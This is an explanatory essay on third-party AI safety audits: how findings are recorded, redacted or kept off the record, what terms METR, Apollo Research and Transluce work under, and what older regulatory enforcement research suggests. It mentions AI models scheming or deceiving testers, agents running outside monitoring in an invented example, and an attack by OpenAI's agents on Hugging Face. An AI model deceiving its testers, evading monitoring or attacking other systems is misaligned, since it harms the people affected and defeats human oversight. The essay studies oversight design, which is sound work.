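# Off-the-record findings and informal enforcement in third-party AI safety audits

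## What does it mean to handle an AI safety concern off the record?

In a third-party AI safety audit, an outside organisation with access to non-public information examines an AI company's models or safety practices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines this work as verifying the company's claims about safety and security and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" in the title refers to general-purpose AI whose performance is no more than a year behind the best in existence. The company that builds the AI is the developer, and the outside organisation is the evaluator, or auditor.

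Audits exist because developers withhold much of the evidence about safety. Anthropic gave two reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026): some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as figures on computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator reads this material on the public's behalf and reports what it implies.

There is still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026, and audits vary greatly in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on a single internal document and called it "relatively lightweight". For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the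 risks from AI agents that they use internally. In the deepest arrangement so far, embedded evaluators work inside the developer's offices and systems for a period. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had started to give one such team employee-like access. A month later OpenAI, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, named four organisations for a more limited pilot.

The evaluators that come up most often are these:

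- METR, a nonprofit whose stated purpose is to inform the public about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning AI models that covertly work against their developers. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI.
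- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, studies model behaviours such as deception and manipulation and builds open tools for doing so.
- The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies that test models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, their tests turned up safety issues that developers then fixed.

### An auditor is not an inspector

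An auditor works under a contract with the developer. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for example, OpenAI approves the individual evaluators, decides on their requests for more access, and may ask for redactions before the report is published. The auditor cannot order a developer to act on a finding. If the developer ignores one, the auditor can raise it with more senior people at the company, tell the public as much as the contract permits, or withdraw from the audit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

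A regulator gets its authority from a statute. A workplace-safety inspector can typically enter a site, demand documents and issue a citation with a fine without the employer's consent, and the courts will back the inspector up. The law usually also requires the agency to keep records and give reasons for its actions, and a legislature can call its head in to explain them. A third-party AI auditor owes the public only what its contract and its own policies provide for.

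Some organisations fall between auditors and regulators. The British and American institutes belong to governments, but they have tested unreleased models with the developers' agreement, so their power to penalise has been closer to an auditor's. METR works with developers and also gives technical help to the European AI Office, which has enforcement powers. Brundage and colleagues say that auditing complements regulation but does not replace it.

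This difference means that an auditor gives up more than a regulator does by handling a concern informally. A regulator that settles for a warning can still impose a penalty next time, and the firm knows it. An auditor can't impose penalties, and nearly all its leverage comes from the written finding and who gets to read it. If it agrees to leave a concern out of the record, it loses most of that leverage. Evidence that friendly warnings work for agencies that can impose fines therefore doesn't necessarily apply to auditors.

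### Three choices inside the word "informal"

A finding is an evaluator's or inspector's conclusion that a hazard, failure or breach exists. In AI, findings often identify a hazard where there has been no breach. As Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the science of how people might lose control of AI is young, and developers do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify. Assessing risk therefore depends largely on judgment, and the person who holds a finding has a lot of discretion over what to do with it.

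That discretion covers three separate decisions, and people who speak of handling something informally often mean all of them at once.

An off-the-record finding is a concern that the evaluator raises with the developer but leaves out of the written audit record. It differs from a private record, which is a written finding that someone keeps and can consult later but does not publish.

Another question is whether to penalise. Informal enforcement seeks correction through advice, warning or agreement, while formal enforcement uses a citation, order, fine or prosecution with legal effect. A warning letter is therefore informal, even though it is written down and may stay in a file for decades.

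The remaining decision is whether to publish, and if so how much.

There are eight combinations of whether a concern is written down, whether it is formally penalised, and whether it is published. Only five are possible, because an unwritten concern cannot be formally penalised or published. A penalty with legal effect needs a document, and a publication is itself a record.

| Handling | Record | Penalty | Publication | Who can do it |
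|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten remark | No | No | No | Auditor or regulator |
| Private record | Yes | No | No | Auditor or regulator |
| Published finding | Yes | No | Yes | Auditor or regulator |
| Confidential order or fine | Yes | Yes | No | Regulator only |
| Published penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regulator only |

Evaluators already put some findings on record privately, an option that arguments about informality tend to overlook when they treat a public fine as the only alternative to an unrecorded conversation. For its spring 2026 study, METR wrote a private report for each participating developer, separate from the public one. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its contract bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce finds a problem with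 one of those models, the finding will be on record, but it will not be public or carry a penalty.

The table's yes-or-no entries also hide differences of degree. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, but readers had little evidence with which to check the conclusions. This case only just belongs in the third row as a published finding. Records also vary, from a line in one evaluator's notebook to a dated entry that the developer has seen and confirmed.

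### An invented example

The following case is invented. An embedded evaluator is talking with an engineer about the developer's monitoring software, which reads logs of what AI agents do inside the company and flags anything suspicious. The engineer mentions in passing that the software never receives logs from one group of agents, which a research team launches through an older system. The evaluator tells the manager in charge, who agrees the gap exists and promises to close it within two weeks. Nobody knows of any harm, and the gap is quite possibly legal.

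Concerns of this kind are realistic. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists both the model itself and whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments among the factors that affect risk. Testing the finished model would never reveal a gap in monitoring. An evaluator would learn of one only if somebody mentioned it or the evaluator searched the company's systems.

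Suppose also that the repair stalls partway, as repairs often do, though nobody has lied about it. After two weeks the software covers most of the missing agents, but the rest have to wait for a migration that keeps being delayed. What happens next depends on how the evaluator handled the concern.

The evaluator might have accepted the promise and written nothing. A year later, only the evaluator, the engineer and the manager would know about the problem, and any of them might have forgotten it or changed jobs. If some agents were still running outside the monitoring, the manager could say in good faith that the team had dealt with that the previous winter, and the next evaluator would have no record of the original problem or of what the team had promised.

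The evaluator might instead have made a private record, a dated entry describing the gap, the promised fix and the deadline, with space for the result of a later check. The evaluator's organisation keeps the entry and sends a copy to a committee of the developer's board. The entry need not name the engineer. On day fifteen, somebody has a reason to ask whether the fix was made. A year later, both organisations can look up the entry, as can a new evaluator or a regulator with a right to the file. But another developer with the same gap in its own monitoring still doesn't know about it.

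Publishing the report would tell that other developer about the gap. The evaluator would probably wait until the gap was closed, since describing an unmonitored route could help people misuse it. The evaluator might also need the audited developer's help, because the contract may require either independent proof or an attestation, the developer's formal confirmation, for anything learned in conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research on such a rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. If the report is published, anyone can compare the promise with the result a year later.

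A published penalty requires a regulator and a legal duty that the developer has breached. If its contract or the law allows, the evaluator passes the concern to the regulator, which investigates, fines the developer and announces the fine. As with publication, anyone can still find out about the lapse a year later. The lapse is also part of the developer's legal history, so a second one would look like a repeat offence. Other developers learn that such a gap can occur and what the penalty is. The effect of one firm's penalty on other firms' behaviour is called general deterrence. This is the slowest of the four ways, though. An investigation can easily outlast the two weeks in which the manager offered to fix the problem for nothing, and the developer's lawyers may well advise everyone to stop talking in the meantime.

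### The bargain

A conscientious evaluator might choose to write nothing because employees may stop speaking informally if each remark becomes a numbered finding. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, and that auditors need "access to people, primarily". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar point in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), saying that employees show evaluators their blind spots. Von Arx also observed that only two of OpenAI's four outside assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees.

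The case for handling a concern off the record is that the developer will talk more frankly with the evaluator and fix problems sooner. In exchange, the evaluator accepts that the developer will be less accountable and the public will know less.

Keeping findings off the record could lead a developer to fix more hazards or fewer. In a hypothetical case, employees mention ten hazards to an evaluator who writes nothing down, but would mention only five to one who records everything, and the developer would fix all five. If the developer fixes six of the ten, staying off the record gets one more hazard fixed. If it fixes four, one fewer gets fixed. This comparison covers only the hazards at a single developer. It leaves out what other companies might have learned from the findings, as well as Cotra's worry that nobody can develop safety standards while everyone has to rely on opaque judgment.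 The people who bear those losses have no say when the evaluator and the manager agree to keep findings off the record.

Evaluators who grow close to the staff they audit may also sincerely believe that their silence secures cooperation when it mostly keeps the working relationship pleasant. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks and find that the staff have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called that setup a recipe for "cultural capture", in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees.

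The parts of this bargain can also be offered separately. Suppose the engineer fears being named, the manager fears a fine, and the developer's executives fear bad publicity. A private record that omits the engineer's name would address all three fears and still leave something to check on day fifteen. If people fear any document at all, perhaps because a court could later demand it, only an unwritten remark will keep them talking, and the overseer gives up much more. Which of these fears governs what people tell an overseer is an empirical question. Agencies that police factories, polluters and banks have made similar bargains for decades, and some have left enough records to show how they turned out.

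## What may AI evaluators write down and publish today?

METR dates its first risk assessment of commercial models, GPT-4 and Claude, to March 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes that work as informal pilots, all under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or duty to report its findings to anyone outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the findings to influence a release.

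Three arrangements from autumn 2026 show that evaluators now have much better terms: METR's at Anthropic, and those of Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI. In each, the evaluator writes a public report, the developer can require or request removals, and the evaluator may tell readers about the effect of those removals. The limits the evaluators have described mostly concern what they may publish, and they seem to have a good deal of freedom in what they write down privately.

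### The terms side by side

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a combined effort of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When Anthropic announced the arrangement in mid-October, Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that METR's six staff could publish their conclusions without a veto from the company, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could require redactions of certain sensitive findings. The two accounts are compatible, because Anthropic controlled how much of the supporting evidence others could read but not what METR concluded.

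Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI begins in mid-November, and Transluce's six-week pilot there begins in early December. Neither has produced a report yet, so only METR's arrangement has a track record.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the text | METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely | Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations | Transluce has editorial control, within two restrictions |
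| Grounds for redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether Anthropic used its right, and whether findings depended significantly on redacted material | How redactions affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions |

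Evaluators get special access in order to see non-public information, so a developer's right to remove such information covers almost everything that distinguishes an audit from an outsider's test of the released product. Of the three evaluators, only Apollo has announced a limit on the developer's motive for removing it. That limit is hard to police, since an unfavourable finding will usually rest on confidential evidence and OpenAI can then cite the confidentiality. Still, Apollo could invoke the limit if OpenAI left a flattering figure in the report but asked Apollo to cut an embarrassing one from the same dataset.

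Anthropic had a right to redact, whereas OpenAI can only request redactions, so Transluce has at least some room to refuse. According to Transluce, a disagreement about redactions or access would go first to its contact at OpenAI, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that isn't enough, Transluce can also raise its concerns with the committee directly. The committee is supposed to be independent of the executives, but everyone who would hear the dispute belongs to OpenAI or its foundation, and Transluce did not say in its announcement who makes the final decision. It helps Transluce that the committee will also receive the complete findings, because its members can compare the two versions and see what OpenAI's staff wanted removed.

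*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) summarises seven principles OpenAI laid out for outside assessments, which would also give companies time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers have long done something similar, telling a software company about a flaw and withholding the details until it has a patch. A delay would also make sense for the monitoring gap in the invented example, but it matters whether the final report still mentions the gap. If reports leave out repaired problems, readers can't tell a company that had few problems from one that had many and fixed them before publication.

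### OpenAI's rule on employee conversations

Apollo's agreement has a separate rule for what OpenAI employees say, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's description of it. Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

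Suppose the engineer from the invented example works at OpenAI and tells an Apollo evaluator about the monitoring gap.

OpenAI pre-approves certain employees to talk to Apollo, NPR reported. If anyone else approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators have to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer who isn't pre-approved therefore cannot discuss a concern with Apollo in detail unless the company knows they are talking. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who haven't been pre-approved.

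Once the engineer has mentioned the gap, Apollo can try to confirm it independently. OpenAI has promised Apollo access to monitoring systems and flagged behaviours in the first stage of the pilot, so Apollo might compare the agents that are running with those that appear in the logs. If some are missing, Apollo can base its finding on records instead of the engineer's remark. The finding is then subject to the same redaction requests as any other. This approach protects the engineer best, because the report need not reveal that anybody talked, but it only works for facts that Apollo can check in systems it may search. If the engineer had added that managers had known about the gap since spring and decided to leave it, the only evidence might be in staff messages. Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that none of the four organisations in OpenAI's pilot has access to the company's internal Slack.

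Apollo can also ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirms what the engineer said, Apollo may publish it. The confirmed statement will be stronger evidence than the original remark, because an engineer can be mistaken or out of date and a company will find it hard to deny a fact it has formally confirmed. This is a good argument for the rule. Office conversation is full of rumour and half-understood detail, and publishing it as fact would mislead readers and be unfair to the developer.

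Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed, which can reveal its source. If only three people on the approved list know anything about monitoring, a manager will quickly work out who mentioned the gap. An evaluator who worries about exposing the engineer might decide not to ask for confirmation.

If Apollo does ask and OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal but not the remark. That is hard to do, because a sentence such as "OpenAI declined to confirm that one group of its agents runs unmonitored" would reveal the remark. Apollo would presumably have to write something vaguer, perhaps that OpenAI had declined to attest to a statement about the coverage of its monitoring. Readers would learn roughly where the problem might lie, but they couldn't safely treat the refusal as an admission. OpenAI might refuse because the statement was false, because it exposed a trade secret, or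 because nobody had time to check it. These innocent explanations make it easier for OpenAI to refuse. If embarrassment were the only possible motive, every refusal would amount to a confession, and OpenAI would gain little by refusing.

A remark that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo can't establish stays out of the public report. But the rule, as Apollo describes it, covers only publication, so an evaluator could still note the remark, raise it with OpenAI's managers and use it to guide the next search. Apollo then decides whether to keep a private record of it or leave it as an off-the-record finding.

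A private record may have very few readers, even inside the organisation that keeps it. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. This is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it means that a colleague investigating a similar problem elsewhere might never learn that the record exists.

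I think the most worrying case is the one in which Apollo never requests an attestation.

When that happens, whether to protect the speaker or to keep relations friendly, Apollo has no refusal to report, and its published text will look the same as if the conversation had never happened.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic seems to have the opposite default from Apollo's at OpenAI. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, by Bot Mutiny's account, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which would include what people said in them. In an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) had counted interview answers as non-public evidence, along with internal documents and written replies, and had tried to mark where its conclusions relied on such evidence. On those terms, an interview answer stays in METR's report unless Anthropic removes it, whereas Apollo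 needs OpenAI's permission to include an answer it can't establish for itself. If a busy company does nothing, the public learns the fact only under METR's arrangement.

### Models that only the developer uses

The rule mentioned earlier, that Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, is a different kind of restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model and can read its raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, but its public report will cover only models that OpenAI has already released.

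This bar covers all results about internal models, whether reassuring or disturbing, and OpenAI doesn't have to show that a particular result would expose a trade secret. That avoids some arguments about motive, but it withholds results about the models that the public has most reason to ask about. Apollo Research has argued that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise during internal use, often long before release. Suppose Transluce found that an internal model deceived its testers far more often than the released one. The board's committee would read about it, but the public would see only the results for the released model and might well be reassured.

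The announcement leaves open whether the bar lapses if OpenAI later releases the internal model. If it does, the bar only delays publication. Otherwise, the finding stays private even though millions of people may be using the model.

OpenAI has agreed to other terms elsewhere. One of Apollo's two public reports will partly cover internal deployment. In its first assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is the fourth organisation in the pilot. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. The work may be useful, but the four outside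 organisations assessing OpenAI aren't necessarily all reporting to the public in the same way.

### What Anthropic took out of METR's report

Until this autumn, the redactions that METR disclosed seem to have done little damage. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, Sato wrote in an online comment that METR had removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. None of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Sato thought it reasonable for a company to review a public text that nobody intended as robust formal oversight.

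In March 2026, METR (2026) checked five redactions in connection with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property. METR found these labels broadly appropriate, although one passage was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Anthropic had justified the fifth redaction on public safety grounds, and METR would have added operational security. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it qualified this judgment for part of one passage. For its study of four companies that spring, METR could state that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

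By contrast, readers could see part of the basis for METR's November assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reported that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

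A reader choosing between 1.4 and 1.9 would naturally look to the rest of the evidence, but Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. This ambiguity makes the redactions a greater loss to readers. If the hidden evidence pointed clearly one way, a competent evaluator's summary might be nearly as good as the original, but other experts might interpret ambiguous evidence differently if they could see it.

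Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial reason and, in Anthropic's view, also a safety reason. A document explaining how a company doubled its pace would be valuable to competitors, and if they copied it, everyone would move faster. Developers also withhold material to prevent attacks and misuse. Many of these risks shrink with time, so they are often better reasons for delay than for permanent secrecy. Describing a monitoring gap is much less dangerous once the gap is repaired, and a research trick loses its value once rivals have found it.

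Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the omitted information was highly commercially sensitive and that the company could not give it, or the unredacted report, to the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

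The worry about competitors is a strong argument against publishing the material, but a weaker one against letting a few legislators or their advisers read it in confidence, although documents do leak from parliaments. White's letter cites the same sensitivity for both refusals. The committee, like everyone else without access to the evidence, must therefore rely on METR's reading of it.

### What a right to describe the gaps can do

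Evaluators respond to these restrictions by insisting on the right to tell readers what limited their work. Apollo Research calls such rights "meta-transparency" rights and considers OpenAI's agreement to them an essential part of the pilot. At a minimum, they help readers avoid mistaking a heavily redacted report for a complete one. Readers of METR's assessment know to be less confident in its main estimate, but they don't know whether the missing evidence would raise or lower it. METR also warned that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted kept out.

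The right also puts some pressure on the developer. METR's statement about the redactions made headlines, and within weeks Anthropic was explaining itself to a parliamentary committee. Anthropic conceded nothing on the evidence itself, but a company that expects such attention has a reason to redact less next time. It wouldn't have that reason if the evaluator had to keep quiet.

The freedom to state conclusions has let METR qualify a company's public claim. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true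 figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public sentence in Anthropic's report was defensible but sounded firmer than the private analysis behind it. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference, and under the 2023 agreements METR would have had no right to tell anyone about it.

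### Evidence the evaluators never see

An evaluator can describe a redaction because it has seen the evidence, but it can say much less about evidence it never had access to, so the dispute over OpenAI's pilot has been mainly about access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" after details of an attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI platform Hugging Face alarmed the field. (METR features its own investigation of how the agents behaved in that incident on the front page of its website.) The terms announced in November were narrower. Von Arx told NPR they were like being an employee who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues and had no Slack. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers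 found the conditions unacceptable.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The critics seem to be right about the gap between the promise and the terms, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Ahmad's statement may still well be true, and a pilot can reasonably start with limited access.

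The evaluators also plan to report on these limits. Apollo will list the questions it couldn't assess. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. These disclosures are most useful when the evaluator knows what to ask for. An evaluator who has never heard of the older system in the invented example won't request its logs, so no refusal will appear in the report.

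An evaluator that works without the developer's consent avoids redactions altogether but has much less information to work with. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models done without the companies' involvement. The companies had no contractual right to edit the results, but METR couldn't read internal documents or talk to engineers.

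### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum publishes a standard, AEF-1, for the minimum operating conditions of an evaluation, though no standard yet covers embedded evaluation as a whole. AEF-1 covers the terms on which evaluators work, not the tests they run. Transluce will use it in its final report to document the conditions at OpenAI. Transluce's announcement already describes some of these conditions, including access, how staff are selected, how disputes are handled and who pays.

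Arrangements would be much easier to compare if every evaluator had to answer the same questions in a common format. Each evaluator now decides what to disclose and how to word it. Transluce describes a route for disputes but mentions no rule on employee conversations, so a reader can't tell whether the attestation rule binds Transluce as it does Apollo. OpenAI lists "employee discussions and attestation" among its protocols for embedded assessments in general, which suggests the rule might apply to Transluce too.

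Documenting a restriction doesn't remove it, so a standard description of Anthropic's redactions would not have given Byrne's committee the missing evidence. A published minimum may be more useful earlier, during negotiations, because an evaluator asking for better terms can then cite something other than its own preferences. Transluce will soon have a chance to try this with OpenAI. They plan to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, and have not yet settled the details.

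## Why do regulators often warn instead of citing?

Inspectors of factories, rivers and nursing homes have handled findings informally for much longer than AI evaluators, who have only a few years' experience of it. Researchers who studied these inspectors in the 1970s and 1980s found that many preferred to give a warning or negotiate a repair rather than issue a citation. The inspectors had good reasons, but most of those reasons depended on being able to punish the firm if talking failed.

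### The harm done by citing every breach

Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan made the classic case against strict enforcement in *Going by the Book* (1982). They argued that no rulebook can cover every way a large, changing economy causes harm. An inspector who faithfully enforces each regulation in a factory antagonises the firm, they wrote, and may still do nothing about "more serious sources of risk that happen to lie outside the rulebook" (quoted in Scholz, *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, 1984).

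Strict enforcement can also prevent a better fix. Scholz describes a California manufacturer whose metal-rolling operation gave off hydrocarbons. The law required a scrubber, a device that cleans the exhaust. The company persuaded the local air pollution agency that switching to a thicker oil would cut emissions more than a scrubber would, and the switch saved millions of dollars.

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, add that punishment also creates problems for the agency. A mining inspectorate that prefers to punish will spend more time in court than in mines. Firms look for loopholes, the agency writes narrower rules to close them, and whole industries learn to resist. Braithwaite had also watched inspections of nursing homes, where some managers took pride in their care and resented being treated as cheats. One administrator complained that inspectors from one agency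 "always assume the worst", but got on well with a team from another.

Penalties and the fights over them cause nearly all of this harm, and keeping written records causes very little. Lenient agencies often kept track of firms. Scholz notes that British factory inspectors routinely classified firms as cooperative or uncooperative, and that American agencies had formal and informal ways of remembering troublemakers. Bardach and Kagan's argument therefore supports a private record at least as well as it supports an unwritten remark.

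### Bargain and bluff on English rivers

Hawkins, in *Environment and Enforcement* (1984), reported on 30 months of fieldwork with water pollution officers in Britain. Under the law they enforced, a polluter was criminally liable whether or not it had meant any harm, but the officers prosecuted only as a last resort.

The water authorities described in *Compliance Without Coercion* (Reiss 1985), a book review, had a lot of room to bargain. They negotiated a separate discharge licence with each firm instead of applying a general standard. Officers tolerated some pollution as long as it stayed within limits, attracted no public attention and didn't encourage the firm to do it again. They sympathised with family farms that could hardly afford the remedy. They also knew that many spills at large firms happened because a supervisor forgot to pass on an instruction or somebody was covering for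 a colleague on holiday. Prosecuting whoever had turned the valve would have done little to prevent another spill.

When a polluter resisted, the officers bluffed. The courts were slow and the fines were small, so officers exaggerated the likelihood and size of a penalty. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, they talked more about the humiliation of a court appearance than about the fine. Reiss was uneasy about this, and warned that if lawmakers give officers a duty without adequate means to carry it out, the officers will be tempted to make threats they have no authority to make.

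Bluffing also depends on the other side knowing less than the officer. That may have been true of a farmer, but it is much less likely with a company whose lawyers have read the statute. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that such a fragile tactic would last long in the more litigious United States.

### The enforcement pyramid

In their theory of responsive regulation, Ayres and Braithwaite argue that an agency's response should depend on how the firm behaves. The agency tries persuasion first, becomes tougher if the firm doesn't cooperate, and relents when the firm reforms. They drew this as a pyramid. Persuasion is the wide base, where most regulatory activity takes place. The levels above it are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and, at the tip, permanent loss of the licence.

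The middle steps matter because a regulator that can only shut a firm down will rarely dare to do so. Taking a television station off the air for a minor breach would be politically impossible, and the station knows it. The top step matters because firms have more reason to settle early when they can see where resistance leads. A survey of 96 Australian agencies found a group, including the central bank and the broadcasting regulator, that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies "benign big guns", but concede that the survey could not measure whether such agencies achieved more than others.

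Inspectors also start with persuasion because it takes the fewest resources to try, and they usually can't tell at the first visit what kind of manager they are dealing with. Some managers want to obey the law, some care only about money, and some are merely incompetent.

How often warning succeeds depends on the mix of firms. Chester Bowles, who helped run American price controls during the Second World War, thought that about 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would always try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey if the threat to punish the 5 percent was convincing. Scholz cites these figures, as do Ayres and Braithwaite, but the figures are one official's impression. Coglianese (2024), in *Revisiting Bowles's Aphorism*, challenges the assumption behind them and argues that better compliance takes more than going after a few "bad apples". If lapses are common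 among ordinary firms too, an agency can't safely scrutinize only those with a bad reputation.

### Scholz's enforcement game

Scholz asked why a firm that cares only about its own costs would cooperate with a lenient regulator instead of exploiting it. He treated enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if neither does.

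Suppose in each period a firm gets 3 if it complies and the regulator is lenient, 5 if it evades a lenient regulator, and 1 if it evades a hostile one. It gets less than 1 if it complies and the regulator is hostile, perhaps because it has to meet every technical demand as well as the rule's real purpose. Evading is better for the firm in both cases, so it will evade if it meets the regulator only once.

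If the regulator and the firm deal with each other repeatedly, the firm risks losing the regulator's leniency when it evades. Suppose the regulator starts out lenient and turns permanently hostile once it detects evasion, which it does with probability *p* in any period when the firm evades. The discount factor δ is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth to the firm today. It is low if the firm is impatient or doubts there will be a next period.

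By evading now, the firm gains 5 − 3 = 2. If the regulator finds out, the firm gets 1 instead of 3 in every later period, a loss of 2 each time. Today's value of that loss is

2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ).

The regulator finds out with probability *p*, so complying pays when

*p* × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2.

Dividing by 2 and multiplying by (1 − δ) gives *p*δ ≥ 1 − δ, and therefore

δ ≥ 1/(1 + *p*).

The same condition applies to a firm that plans to keep evading until the regulator catches it, because the firm makes the same comparison in each period.

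The firm complies if its discount factor is at least 0.5 when the regulator detects every evasion, 0.67 when it detects half, and 0.8 when it detects a quarter. Scholz put the discount factor of an average industrial company at about 0.8 a year. If each period lasts a year, such a company would have a clear reason to comply when the regulator detects half of all evasions, but would be indifferent when it detects a quarter.

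Inspectors with fewer sites to cover were in a much better position to be friendly. Scholz cites Bardach and Kagan's count of 1,515 sites for each inspector at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), against 63 at California's milk and dairy division. Many of the OSHA inspectors Bardach and Kagan interviewed remembered at least one firm that had earned their trust and then used the lighter inspections to cheat.

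Scholz recommended a more forgiving regulator than the one in this example, one that plays tit for tat: it is tough after a period of evasion and lenient again once the firm complies. A firm on a permanent blacklist has no reason to reform. But poor detection does similar damage under tit for tat. Scholz represented it as a longer wait before the regulator learns what the firm did. If the wait doubles from one year to two, a discount factor of 0.8 falls to 0.64.

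### What happens when the regulator forgets

In the formula, *p* is the chance that evasion leads to hostility. If an inspector notices half of all evasions and the agency follows up only half of those, *p* is 0.25. A firm that expects the agency to back down can discount the threat just as a firm that expects to escape notice can.

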